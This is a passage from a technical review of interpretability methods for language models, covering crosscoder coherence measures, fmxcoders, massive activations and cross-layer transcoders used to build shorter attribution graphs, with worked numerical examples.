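A total over all layers can also hide large differences between them. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, an acausal crosscoder for a small model trained on children's stories preserved over 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, but only 13% of the last one's. Its dictionary had only twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, so a larger one might do better in the late layers. Giving all layers about equal weight in training, as Lindsey and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee that a crosscoder describes every layer equally well.

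The 2024 note's strongest evidence for shared structure is a comparison that holds the total number of features equal, and none of these outside studies repeated it. Barez and colleagues still cite the note in their 2026 survey when they describe how crosscoders remove duplicate features and simplify circuits.

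## Do crosscoder features depend on as many layers as they appear to?

The layer profiles in Anthropic's 2024 note come from decoder norms, which show the layers a feature writes to but not the layers it reads from. Demou and colleagues therefore measured both.

### Two ways to count layers

For a feature in a crosscoder with L layers, the two measures are

norm coherence = sum of the decoder norms at all layers / largest decoder norm at any layer

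functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_L) / largest S

S_l = average of |activity − activity without layer l| / activity

To find the activity without layer l, the researchers set that layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input, leaving the other layers' inputs and the language model itself unchanged. S_l is only meaningful on tokens where the feature is active, because elsewhere the formula divides by almost zero. Both measures range from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to L, when all layers count equally.

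For example, suppose a feature covers three layers and has an activity of 2:

| Layer | Decoder norm | Activity without this layer | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |

norm coherence = 2.7 / 1.0 = 2.7

functional coherence = 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25

The decoder norms suggest a feature that spans all three layers, but most of its activity comes from layer 1.

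Demou and colleagues applied both measures to their BatchTopK crosscoders, which covered eight neighbouring middle layers and averaged 64 active features per token. In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2.

Functional coherence is a rough count of the layers a feature depends on. A value of 2 can come from one layer with S = 0.7 and seven with S = 0.1, rather than from exactly two layers. Setting a layer to zero also removes its average activation, which is the same on every token. If that average adds 3 to a feature's input and the bias subtracts 3, removing the layer can switch the feature off even if the layer carries no information about the current token.

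### Proposed causes and remedies

Demou and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that a feature's vectors at layer 5 are linked to its vectors at layer 6 only by the single activity they share. The other is that training does not favor a feature that reads eight layers over one that reads a single layer, as long as both reconstruct the activations equally well.

Their alternative, the fmxcoder (short for factorized masked crosscoder), has a remedy for each. Factorisation links the layers. Instead of learning every encoder weight separately, the fmxcoder computes the weight for dimension j of the residual stream, feature i and layer l from three small matrices:

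weight = trace(A_j B_i C_l)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each dimension j has a matrix A_j, each feature i has a matrix B_i, and each layer l has a matrix C_l. All features share the A and C matrices, so what is learned from one feature about how layers relate also affects the others. The decoder has the same form.

In the main experiments, an fmxcoder has about as many weights as an ordinary crosscoder. For Pythia-410M, B_i has 302 × 27 = 8,154 entries, while a feature in an ordinary crosscoder has 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 encoder weights. At this size, factorisation therefore hardly restricts which vectors a feature can have. Its benefit probably comes from how the shared matrices change training.

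Masking discourages features from relying on a single layer. For each training token, it sets each layer's input to zero with probability p, usually 5%, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct every layer. Suppose a concept has strength 1 at all eight layers. A feature that reads only one layer loses all its activity on 5% of tokens, so its average squared error is 0.05 at each layer it reconstructs. A feature that gets an eighth of its activity from each layer loses an eighth when one is missing, so its average squared error is about 0.008.

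In Pythia-410M, neither remedy raised functional coherence by itself, but together they roughly doubled it.

### Results on four models

Demou and colleagues compared reconstruction error and ran a probing test. For each of six text classification tasks, such as recognising a text's language or a news story's topic, they picked the single feature that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score on new examples.

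| Model | Measure | SAE | Crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | F1 (%) | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| | Error | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | F1 (%) | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| | Error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | F1 (%) | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| | Error | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | F1 (%) | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |
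| | Error | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |

Error is measured as mean squared error, which isn't comparable between models because their activations differ in size. Ordinary crosscoders had the highest error in all four models and the lowest F1 in three. The fmxcoders had the highest F1 in all four, and their error was about the same as the SAEs' or lower in every model except Gemma 2 2B.

The best scores came without masking, when functional coherence was about 2 in Pythia-410M. Raising the masking probability in that model from 0 to 10% increased functional coherence to about 4 but lowered F1 by up to 14 points. The improvement over ordinary crosscoders therefore didn't come from features that depend on more layers.

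The low scores also don't show a limit of crosscoders in general, because multiplying out an fmxcoder's small matrices gives an ordinary crosscoder with exactly the same features and scores. Ordinary training didn't find that crosscoder, and a different learning rate or starting point might have done better.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each feature's strongest examples shared a meaning or only a surface pattern such as punctuation. It classified 128 to 405 features as meaningful in the ordinary crosscoders and 1,195 to 3,319 in the fmxcoders with 5% masking. Because these fmxcoders combine both remedies, the comparison can't show which one helped.

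In the Gemma 2 2B fmxcoder, a feature for US states and cities has a functional coherence of 6.9, while one for digits has 1.0. Their norm coherences are much closer, at 6.7 and 5.8. Demou and colleagues conclude that features that depend on many layers tend to detect concepts, while features that depend on one layer tend to detect surface patterns. But their examples come from the two extremes, so the examples don't show how strong the relationship is across the dictionary.

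The paper acknowledges that its experiments covered only eight middle layers, one sparsity rule and one dictionary size, with a single training run for each variant in the main results. The best masking probability and matrix sizes seem to depend on the model and the data, and the paper has no method for choosing them in advance. It also warns that cheap judges like GPT-4o-mini are not always reliable at distinguishing meaning from grammatical role.

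### When several layers hold the same information

A crosscoder can learn a feature that spans layers and still have low functional coherence, because if several layers contain copies of the same information, its encoder needs to read only one of them. Demou and colleagues instead treat low functional coherence as a failure to learn such features.

Suppose a language model represents chess with strength 1 at all eight layers whenever the text is about chess. One encoder could read only the fourth layer, while another could take an eighth of its feature's activity from each layer. Both features would have an activity of 1 on the same tokens and could reconstruct the chess representation perfectly at every layer. Both would have a norm coherence of 8, but functional coherence would be 1 for the first and 8 for the second. The language model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes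 only from the encoders.

The weakly causal crosscoders of Lindsey and colleagues are an extreme case. Each feature reads only one layer, so its functional coherence is 1 by design, no matter how many later layers contain its concept.

An encoder may gain little from reading a second or third layer, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream contain mostly the same vectors, including the ones that interfere. Extra layers would help more if the interference in each were independent, because averaging would then cancel some of it.

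The masking results also suggest that the information is available in more layers than an unmasked encoder uses. In Pythia-410M, raising the masking probability from 0 to 10% doubled functional coherence, while reconstruction error rose by only about 5%. The crosscoder could evidently get its features from more layers and reconstruct the activations almost as well. But masking may change which features the crosscoder learns, so this doesn't prove that the extra layers contained the original features' concepts.

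Low functional coherence limits what a researcher can conclude from an active feature. If the feature's activity depends on two of the eight layers, the crosscoder has detected the concept at about two layers and filled in the other six using fixed decoder vectors. Suppose the encoder detects the chess concept at layer 10, but the model removes it at layer 12 on one token. The feature stays active, so the crosscoder's reconstruction of layer 12 still contains chess.

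Decoder norms still provide some evidence, because training fits them to the real activations at every layer. A large norm at layer 12 means that, on average over many tokens, the feature's activity helps predict the activations there. A crosscoder is therefore useful for finding concepts that might persist, but testing whether one persists on a particular token requires measuring each layer separately. Balcells and colleagues did this by correlating the activities of features from separate SAEs.

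### Features that seem specific to one model or layer

The sparsity rule can also distort how widely a feature seems to spread. The clearest evidence is the false chat-only features that the summed penalty produced in Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues call the two causes complete shrinkage (the penalty pushes a decoder vector to zero) and latent decoupling (other features reconstruct the concept). To detect these errors, they take the decoder vector of a feature that seems specific to the chat model and find the multiple β that best fits the original model's activations h:

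β = the value that minimises the total of ‖β × activity × decoder vector − h‖²

They calculate β for the chat model in the same way and divide the first value by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. With the summed penalty, 67% of the features that seemed specific to the chat model had a ratio above 0.6, compared with 1 of 134 with BatchTopK. In four other pairs of models, the false rate with the summed penalty ranged from 50% to 98%.

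Decoupling seems especially likely between layers, because a concept may appear in early layers on some tokens and in late layers on others. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested a similar case with artificial data for two models. When a concept was rarely active in both models at the same time, the crosscoder represented it with features specific to each model. A crosscoder trained on two layers would probably split a concept in the same way if the concept were rarely active at both layers on the same token.

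However, the β test doesn't transfer directly from comparing models to comparing layers. It applies one model's decoder vector to the other model's activations, which makes sense when both models represent a concept in similar directions. Across layers, feature drift could make the ratio low even when both layers represent the concept.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, provide a more direct comparison. They trained crosscoders with 8,192 features on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B and counted a feature as specific to one layer if that layer had more than 90% of its decoder norm. With the summed penalty, the result depended heavily on the penalty's strength:

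| Penalty strength λ | Active features per token | Specific to layer 12 | Specific to layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,708 | 7.3% | 20.8% |
| 0.003 | 620 | 0.06% | 7.1% |
| 0.01 | 63 | 0.02% | 1.1% |

No feature was specific to either layer when the crosscoder used a penalty on the norm of the joined decoder vectors, or when it used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations on each token. So whether a crosscoder finds layer-specific features depends partly on its sparsity rule. The effect was small at 63 active features per token, close to the 64 that Demou and colleagues used. Delisle and Tan did not check whether the concepts were missing from the other layer, so the counts may include both real differences and errors. When they gave the crosscoder two identical copies of layer 12, even the summed penalty produced no features specific to one copy.

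BatchTopK's bias toward shared features can cause the opposite error. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* found that crosscoders trained on artificial data learned shared concepts before concepts specific to one model. In the paper's comparison of Llama and Qwen models, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had on average 11% of their decoder norm in Qwen.

One remedy is to reserve some features for each model. On the artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts specific to one model but usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts assigned to only one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and gave them only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. The features specific to one model then became easier to interpret, since fewer of them combined unrelated concepts.

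A bias towards sharing features between layers would make concepts look more persistent than they are, and might contribute to the high norm coherence that Demou and colleagues found. Complete shrinkage can't explain their result, because their crosscoders don't penalize decoder norms and because shrinkage would lower norm coherence.

### Very large activations

Another source of error is the language model's own activations. At a few token positions, a few dimensions of the residual stream have extremely large values, known as massive activations. Early MLP layers write them, and they make later attention layers attend to those tokens. They can be so large that most of the variance in the residual stream lies along a single direction, called the first principal component. At the middle layer, this direction accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2, 96% in Pythia-1.4B and 78% in Gemma 2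 2B.

A dictionary can reconstruct this direction in many different ways. Suppose the massive activation is the vector (12, 0). One feature with the direction (1, 0) and an activity of 12 would reconstruct it exactly, but so would two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and an activity of 10 each:

10 × (0.6, 0.8) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8) = (12, 0)

The vertical parts of the two features cancel, so removing either feature causes a large error. Both therefore seem important, but another training run could use a completely different pair. TopK does not select between these solutions when both stay within its limit on active features.

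Delisle and Tan tested this in their crosscoders for layers 12 and 16. They ranked features by how much the reconstruction error rose without them, then checked whether each of the top 50 had a close match in a crosscoder trained from another random starting point. Only 2.7% did, but the figure rose to 93.0% when they removed the first principal component from each layer before training and added it back afterwards. The share of the remaining variance that the crosscoder failed to explain also fell, from 35% to 27%.

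This problem therefore occurs in crosscoders that span layers, although the experiment covers only two layers of one model. Across the whole dictionary, about 72% of features had a match with or without the change, so the instability is concentrated in the features that matter most for reconstruction. Scaling the two layers' outputs separately didn't solve the problem, since only 3.3% of the top features matched.

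The residual stream can carry a massive activation through many layers. Features that help reconstruct it may then have large decoder norms at all of those layers and look persistent, even if they don't represent a concept. Demou and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoders could be affected, since BatchTopK SAEs show the same instability. Anthropic's 2024 crosscoders may be less vulnerable because their penalty also depends on how strong each activity is. In the example above, one feature with an activity of 12 has a lower penalty than two whose activities total 20. SAEs with a similar penalty had matches for 95% to 100% of their top 50 features in all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested.

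Massive activations can also make a reconstruction look better than it is. In Pythia-410M, the ordinary crosscoder explained 98.6% of the variance, but the cosine similarity between its reconstructions and the real activations averaged only 0.87. A few massive activations could account for this difference, because they dominate the variance while the average cosine gives every token equal weight.

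## How does a cross-layer transcoder shorten a traced path?

In a graph of per-layer features, a researcher has to trace a concept back to its source one copy at a time. In their 2024 note, Lindsey and colleagues proposed tracing directly from feature i, which reads layer 10, to feature j, which reads layer 1 and writes to every later layer. At layer 10, j writes its activity multiplied by a fixed decoder vector, and that activity depends only on what the encoder read at layer 1. Nothing from layers 2 to 9 enters the calculation, so the researcher can attribute the written vector directly to j.

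With a separate SAE for each layer, the same trace takes nine steps, and a missing feature at any step can break it. Lindsey and colleagues hoped direct attribution would reveal circuits with far fewer steps than the model has layers.

### From the residual stream to MLP outputs

The crosscoder in this proposal reconstructs the residual stream, including information that passes through layers unchanged. If layer 1 writes a chess vector and no later layer changes it, feature j needs a decoder vector for chess at all ten layers.

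In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published a circuit-tracing method based on the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features predict MLP outputs instead. Feature j then has to write the chess vector only once, at layer 1, because the residual stream carries it to layer 10. The feature needs another decoder vector for chess only at layers where the MLP writes about chess again.

Let x_ℓ be the residual stream that the MLP in layer ℓ reads, and y_ℓ that MLP's output. The CLT computes

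f_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ f_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ f_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ f_ℓ

Here f_ℓ lists the activities of the features that read layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the prediction of y_ℓ. For example, the prediction for layer 3 is the sum of what the features reading layers 1, 2 and 3 write to that layer. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for training CLTs, gives the equations for per-layer and cross-layer transcoders side by side. The two differ only in their decoders.

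Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. The 18-layer research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers of features. Features in the first of these layers have 17 decoder vectors each and features in the last have one, so the average is nine if features are spread evenly across the layers.

Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to minimise

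loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c × D_ℓ,i × f_ℓ,i)

The first term is the squared error, summed over the layers. In the sparsity penalty, D_ℓ,i is the norm of all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, λ sets the penalty's strength, and c sets how quickly the penalty levels off. Tanh (hyperbolic tangent) is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large inputs. With c at 1, a feature whose activity times norm is 0.5 adds 0.46 to the sum, and one with a product of 3 adds 0.995. Doubling the second feature's activity adds only another 0.005.

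The penalty is therefore close to a count of the clearly active features, and it does little to shrink strong features. A strongly active feature can also write to more layers with almost no increase in the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU and tanh together did slightly better than the alternatives they tried, but they suspect other choices would work about as well.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) sets the number of active features directly. It pools the features of all L layers and keeps the L × k with the highest scores. With 12 layers and k = 10, 120 features are active, and one layer might have 40 of them while another has two.

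CLTs use their later decoder vectors. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines two openly available CLTs, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and measures how much of each feature's decoder norm goes to layers after the one it reads. For features that don't line up with a single neuron of the model, the share is generally above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group of features that do match a neuron has a share of around 0.5. A high share is partly expected for early features, because they have many later layers to write to. In their own CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most are in between.

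### The replacement model

A trained CLT can replace the model's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. At each layer, it computes the activations of the features that read from that layer, then replaces the MLP's output with the sum of what those features and all features from earlier layers write there. The attention layers work as usual.

Errors build up during such a run. The features at layer 2 were trained on the original model's residual stream, but they now read a stream that already contains the CLT's errors from layer 1. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of the test prompts. To leave out easy cases, the researchers chose tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *Replicating Circuit Tracing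 for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a token accuracy of 59% for a CLT trained on GPT-2 small.

A model that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining the original's answer to a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt, with two changes:

- It uses the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run on that prompt and holds them fixed.
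- At every layer and token position, it adds an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the CLT's prediction.

For example, if the MLP's output is (3, 1) and the CLT predicts (2.6, 1.2), the error term is (0.4, −0.2). With these corrections, every layer receives exactly the same residual stream as in the original model, so the local replacement model reproduces all of the original's activations and its output.

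This agreement holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features work the way the MLPs do. The error terms are constants, so they stay the same when a researcher switches off a feature, whereas the real MLPs might respond. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but can be far off elsewhere.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders instead of a cross-layer transcoder to build local replacement models of Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Computing all the edges takes between a few seconds and a minute or two per prompt.

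### Calculating an edge

With attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, JumpReLU is the only nonlinear step left, so everything between one feature's output and another's input is addition and multiplication by constants. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, most of the normalisation can be merged into neighbouring weights, leaving only a rescaling by one number.

Suppose a source feature reads layer p and a target feature reads a later layer q at the same token position. The stream that the target reads is

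x_q = embedding + attention outputs of layers 1 to q + MLP outputs of layers 1 to q − 1

In the local replacement model, each MLP output is a sum of feature contributions and an error term. If the source has activity a and writes with decoder vector d_ℓ at layer ℓ, its total contribution to the MLP outputs in x_q is

a × (d_p + d_(p+1) + … + d_(q−1))

The target takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector e, so the direct effect of the source through the residual stream is

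edge = a × (d_p · e + d_(p+1) · e + … + d_(q−1) · e)

The sum stops at layer q − 1 because the target reads the stream before the MLP in layer q adds its output. With a per-layer transcoder, only the first term remains, since the source writes only to layer p.

For example, suppose the source reads layer 1 with an activity of 2 and the target reads layer 4:

| MLP the source writes to | Dot product with the target's encoder | Contribution |
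|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.3 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Layer 2 | 0.4 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Layer 3 | 0.1 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The graph shows one edge of weight 1.6. Ameisen and colleagues use encoders with no bias, so the weights of all the edges into an active feature add up to its activity. If the target's activity is 2, the source accounts for 80% of it.

When the target is a possible next token instead of a feature, the token's output vector replaces e. The model computes its token scores after the last layer, so the sum includes all of the source's decoder vectors. Goodfire used this sum to measure how strongly features in GPT-2 small promote each possible year after a prompt about a war that lasted "from the year 1711 to 17".

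Attention adds terms to an edge. When its attention pattern is fixed, a head multiplies what it copies by a constant attention weight and a constant matrix. Suppose a head gives the source's position a weight of 0.5, and its matrix turns the source's decoder vectors into a vector whose dot product with e is 0.6. This path contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the edge becomes 2.2. If the target were at a later token position, the direct residual path wouldn't exist, and the edge would be 0.6. The full edge is the sum of the contributions from all such paths, including those that pass through several heads.

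The 0.8 in the table is the virtual weight between the two features, which is the same for every prompt. In principle, researchers could use virtual weights to draw one circuit diagram for all prompts. But millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs have large virtual weights even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active on the same token. An attribution graph leaves out these connections because it includes only features active on its prompt.

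### The same computation as a chain

Per-layer transcoders could represent the worked example with three features for the same concept, C1, C2 and C3, at layers 1, 2 and 3 respectively. If each has an activity of 2 and the same decoder vector as before, the target receives 0.6 from C1, 0.8 from C2 and 0.2 from C3. The total is still 1.6, but it is now split across three edges.

The strongest edge leads to C2, which isn't where the concept started. The researcher has to ask next what activated C2 and C3. Suppose C2 gets all of its input from C1, while C3 gets half from C1 and half from C2. The credit then returns to C1 by four routes:

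| Route | Credit | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| C1 → target | 0.6 | 1 |
| C1 → C2 → target | 0.8 | 2 |
| C1 → C3 → target | 0.1 | 2 |
| C1 → C2 → C3 → target | 0.1 | 3 |

All 1.6 ultimately comes from C1, after an average of about 1.7 steps. This graph has four nodes and six edges. The CLT graph has two nodes and one edge, so its only path has one step.

Combining the contributions also protects small ones from pruning. A researcher who removes weak edges from the chain might lose the 0.2 from C3, but the CLT graph includes it in the 1.6. If many layers each amplify a concept slightly, these small contributions could add up to most of its effect.

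Ameisen and colleagues give a real example, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model should continue with "Denmark". The graph built from per-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen features that read layer 1 replace the whole chain. Paths are also shorter on average with CLTs across many prompts.

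### Why each feature reads only one layer

Each CLT feature reads a single layer, which gives it a definite place in the order of computation, so the graph can't contain the loops that an acausal crosscoder could produce. Features that read the same layer can't affect each other directly, because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it.

A feature may write much of its output at later layers, though, which complicates experiments on the original model. Suppose a researcher strengthens a feature by adding its decoder vectors at layers 1, 2 and 3 as the model runs. The model's own MLP in layer 2 reads the change at layer 1 and may write more of the concept by itself, so also adding the layer 2 vector would count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance, up to a chosen layer, and holding them fixed, so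 that only the layers after it can change in response.

Because each CLT feature reads only one layer, it also lacks information about later layers that an acausal crosscoder could use. In the worked example, suppose that on another prompt the source again has an activity of 2, but the MLP in layer 2 writes nothing. The CLT still predicts a contribution of 0.8 from that layer, and the error term cancels it. The graph then shows an edge of 1.6 from the source and one of −0.8 from the layer 2 error node. Their sum, 0.8, is correct, but the graph doesn't show why layer 2 behaved differently. A larger dictionary might contain another feature that reads layer 2 and cancels the contribution instead.

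Concepts that form gradually are another difficulty. If a concept becomes recognisable only at layer 3, a feature that reads layer 3 can't help predict the MLP outputs at layers 1 and 2, where the model began to build the concept, so the CLT needs other features for those outputs. An acausal crosscoder could use one feature for all three layers.

Weakly causal crosscoders needed a larger dictionary, but this gives only a rough idea of the drawback, because they reconstruct the residual stream, while cross-layer transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs. The drawback may be small, since the ordinary crosscoder features that Demou and colleagues tested mostly depended on only a layer or two.

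### Which steps become one node

A CLT can merge the contributions of several MLPs into one feature if they occur at the same token position and rise and fall together. The MLPs may be amplifying a concept, as in the Copenhagen example, or computing one jointly. In the "red square" example, where layers 10 and 11 each write half of the new feature, one CLT feature can read layer 10, detect the combination, and write half of it to each layer's MLP output.

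| What happens in the model | Per-layer transcoder graph | CLT graph |
|---|---|---|
| The residual stream carries a vector unchanged | no extra node | no extra node |
| Several MLPs amplify a concept | one node per MLP | can be one node |
| Several MLPs jointly compute a concept | one node per MLP | can be one node |
| Attention copies a concept to another position | part of an edge | part of an edge |
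| An MLP computes a new feature from others | a new node | normally a new node |

Attention is the same in both kinds of graph, since neither transcoder replaces the attention layers. Each node belongs to one token position, so a feature active on five tokens has five nodes. If attention copies a concept to a later position and the MLPs there amplify it, the graph has another node at that position.

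A CLT graph, such as the one for the acronym prompt, also doesn't show why attention copied something. Researchers at Fudan University have since added interpretable attention features to graphs built from transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with attention features as a separate type of node.

New features normally stay separate from the features that produce them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct route also connects Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento", so the original model does use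 the intermediate step.

For some computations, it is mathematically impossible to skip the intermediate step with a single feature. Suppose a feature should be active whenever two digits add up to 5, and it reads the digits from separate features. Before JumpReLU, its input is one number that depends on the first digit plus another that depends on the second, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

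If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its input is above the threshold for both. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold, which makes the feature active for a pair that doesn't add up to 5. The CLT therefore needs intermediate features that recognise particular combinations. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph contains features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which activate features for sums ending in 5.

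A cross-layer transcoder can leave out a step that depends on only one earlier feature. The equations allow each of a feature's decoder vectors to point in any direction, so a Dallas feature could write the vector for Dallas at one layer and the vector for Texas at a later one. The graph would then have no separate node for Texas, even if the model had computed Texas from Dallas.

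## How much shorter and more complete are the graphs, and at what cost?

Ameisen and colleagues built graphs of their 18-layer research model from a CLT and from per-layer transcoders (PLTs), with 10 million features of each kind. The CLT graphs had shorter paths and fewer gaps. But a CLT has several times as many weights as PLTs with the same number of features, so CLTs are harder to train, and few are available for open models.

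### Measuring path length

A graph can contain a huge number of paths from the prompt to the output, most of them negligible, so Ameisen and colleagues weight each path by its strength. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then scale the weights of each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. They put these normalised weights in a matrix A, with a row for each target node and a column for each source node. A path's strength is the product of the normalised weights along it.

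For example, suppose a graph has only three nodes: a token's embedding E, a feature F and a possible next token T. F gets an input of 2 from E, while T gets 1 from E and 3 from F. After normalisation, the edges are

| Target | From E | From F |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 |
| T | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The direct path from E to T has a strength of 0.25, and the path through F has a strength of 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the same 0.75, because A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence of every node on every other one, over paths of any length, is

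B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. To find how much influence arrives within a given number of steps, the researchers stop the sum at that power of A and add up the entries that lead from embeddings to the output. In the example, 25% arrives within one step and all of it within two. The average path length is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75

If a chain of three duplicate features replaced F, the 0.75 would take four steps to reach T, and the average would rise to 3.25.

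Because the calculation uses absolute values, an edge that suppresses a feature counts as much as one that activates it. Influence therefore measures how much a path matters but not whether it raises or lowers the output.

### Completeness and replacement scores

A trace stops wherever it reaches an error node. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this matters:

- The *completeness score* is the share of nodes' input that comes from features and embeddings instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
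- The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that comes from embeddings, along paths through features, instead of from error nodes.

Suppose that in the three-node example, F gets only 80% of its input from E and the rest from an error node. T has a weight of 1 and F has a weight of 0.75, its influence on T. The scores are

completeness = (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.91

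replacement = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85

The gap between the two scores grows as paths get longer. If every node gets 80% of its input from features and embeddings, completeness is 0.8 at any path length, but the replacement score falls by a fifth with each step. It would be 0.8 if all paths had one step, 0.51 if they had three and 0.21 if they had seven.

An error node lowers both scores even when it only corrects for a feature that wrote too much. In the earlier example, a CLT feature contributed 1.6 when the true contribution was 0.8, so the error node supplied −0.8. That is a third of the two nodes' combined input to the target, measured in absolute values.

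### Results on the 18-layer model

To illustrate how the two kinds of transcoder differ, Ameisen and colleagues published two pairs of graphs, each pair for a single prompt. One prompt is an analogy about capital cities, and the other is "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone".

| Prompt | Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
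| Examiner interviews | Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Examiner interviews | Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

These numbers describe individual graphs, so they don't show how large the difference is on a typical prompt. To measure that, the researchers averaged results over 260 short passages from a public text collection, but they plotted the averages as curves without printing the values. On average, too, more of the influence arrived within any given number of steps with the CLT. Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change of method. Adding features also improved them a lot, though each increase helped less than the one before.

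In the telephone example, completeness is almost the same for both kinds of transcoder, so they leave about the same share of a typical node's input unexplained. The large gap in the replacement score could come mainly from path length. A rough check is to raise each completeness score to the power of the average number of steps:

CLT: 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60

PLTs: 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

These results are close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The match is partly luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that CLT graphs are more complete mostly because their paths are shorter and so have fewer places where an error node can enter.

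The graphs that researchers actually read are less complete than this, because they prune them first. When they calculate the scores of a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. For another acronym prompt, about an invented "International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues give the results at four settings:

| Share of influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness score |
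|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning at the default setting also removes most of the edges, typically leaving about one in 500.

### The Copenhagen example

The clearest case of a shortened path is the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the CLT graph reduces a chain of seven Copenhagen features to the ones that read layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but it also hides an interaction visible in the PLT graph. There, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then keep strengthening each other in later layers. The researchers' simplified drawing of the CLT graph shows only the layer 1 Copenhagen features, a Denmark feature that reads layer 8, and the output.

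Suppose a Copenhagen feature at layer 1 activates a Denmark feature at layer 5, which makes the MLP in layer 7 write more of the Copenhagen vector. If this happens on most text about Copenhagen, the layer 1 feature can be used to predict what layer 7 will write. Training can then give the layer 1 feature a decoder vector for layer 7. The exchange disappears from the graph, which attributes the whole contribution to the Copenhagen feature even though the Denmark feature caused part of it.

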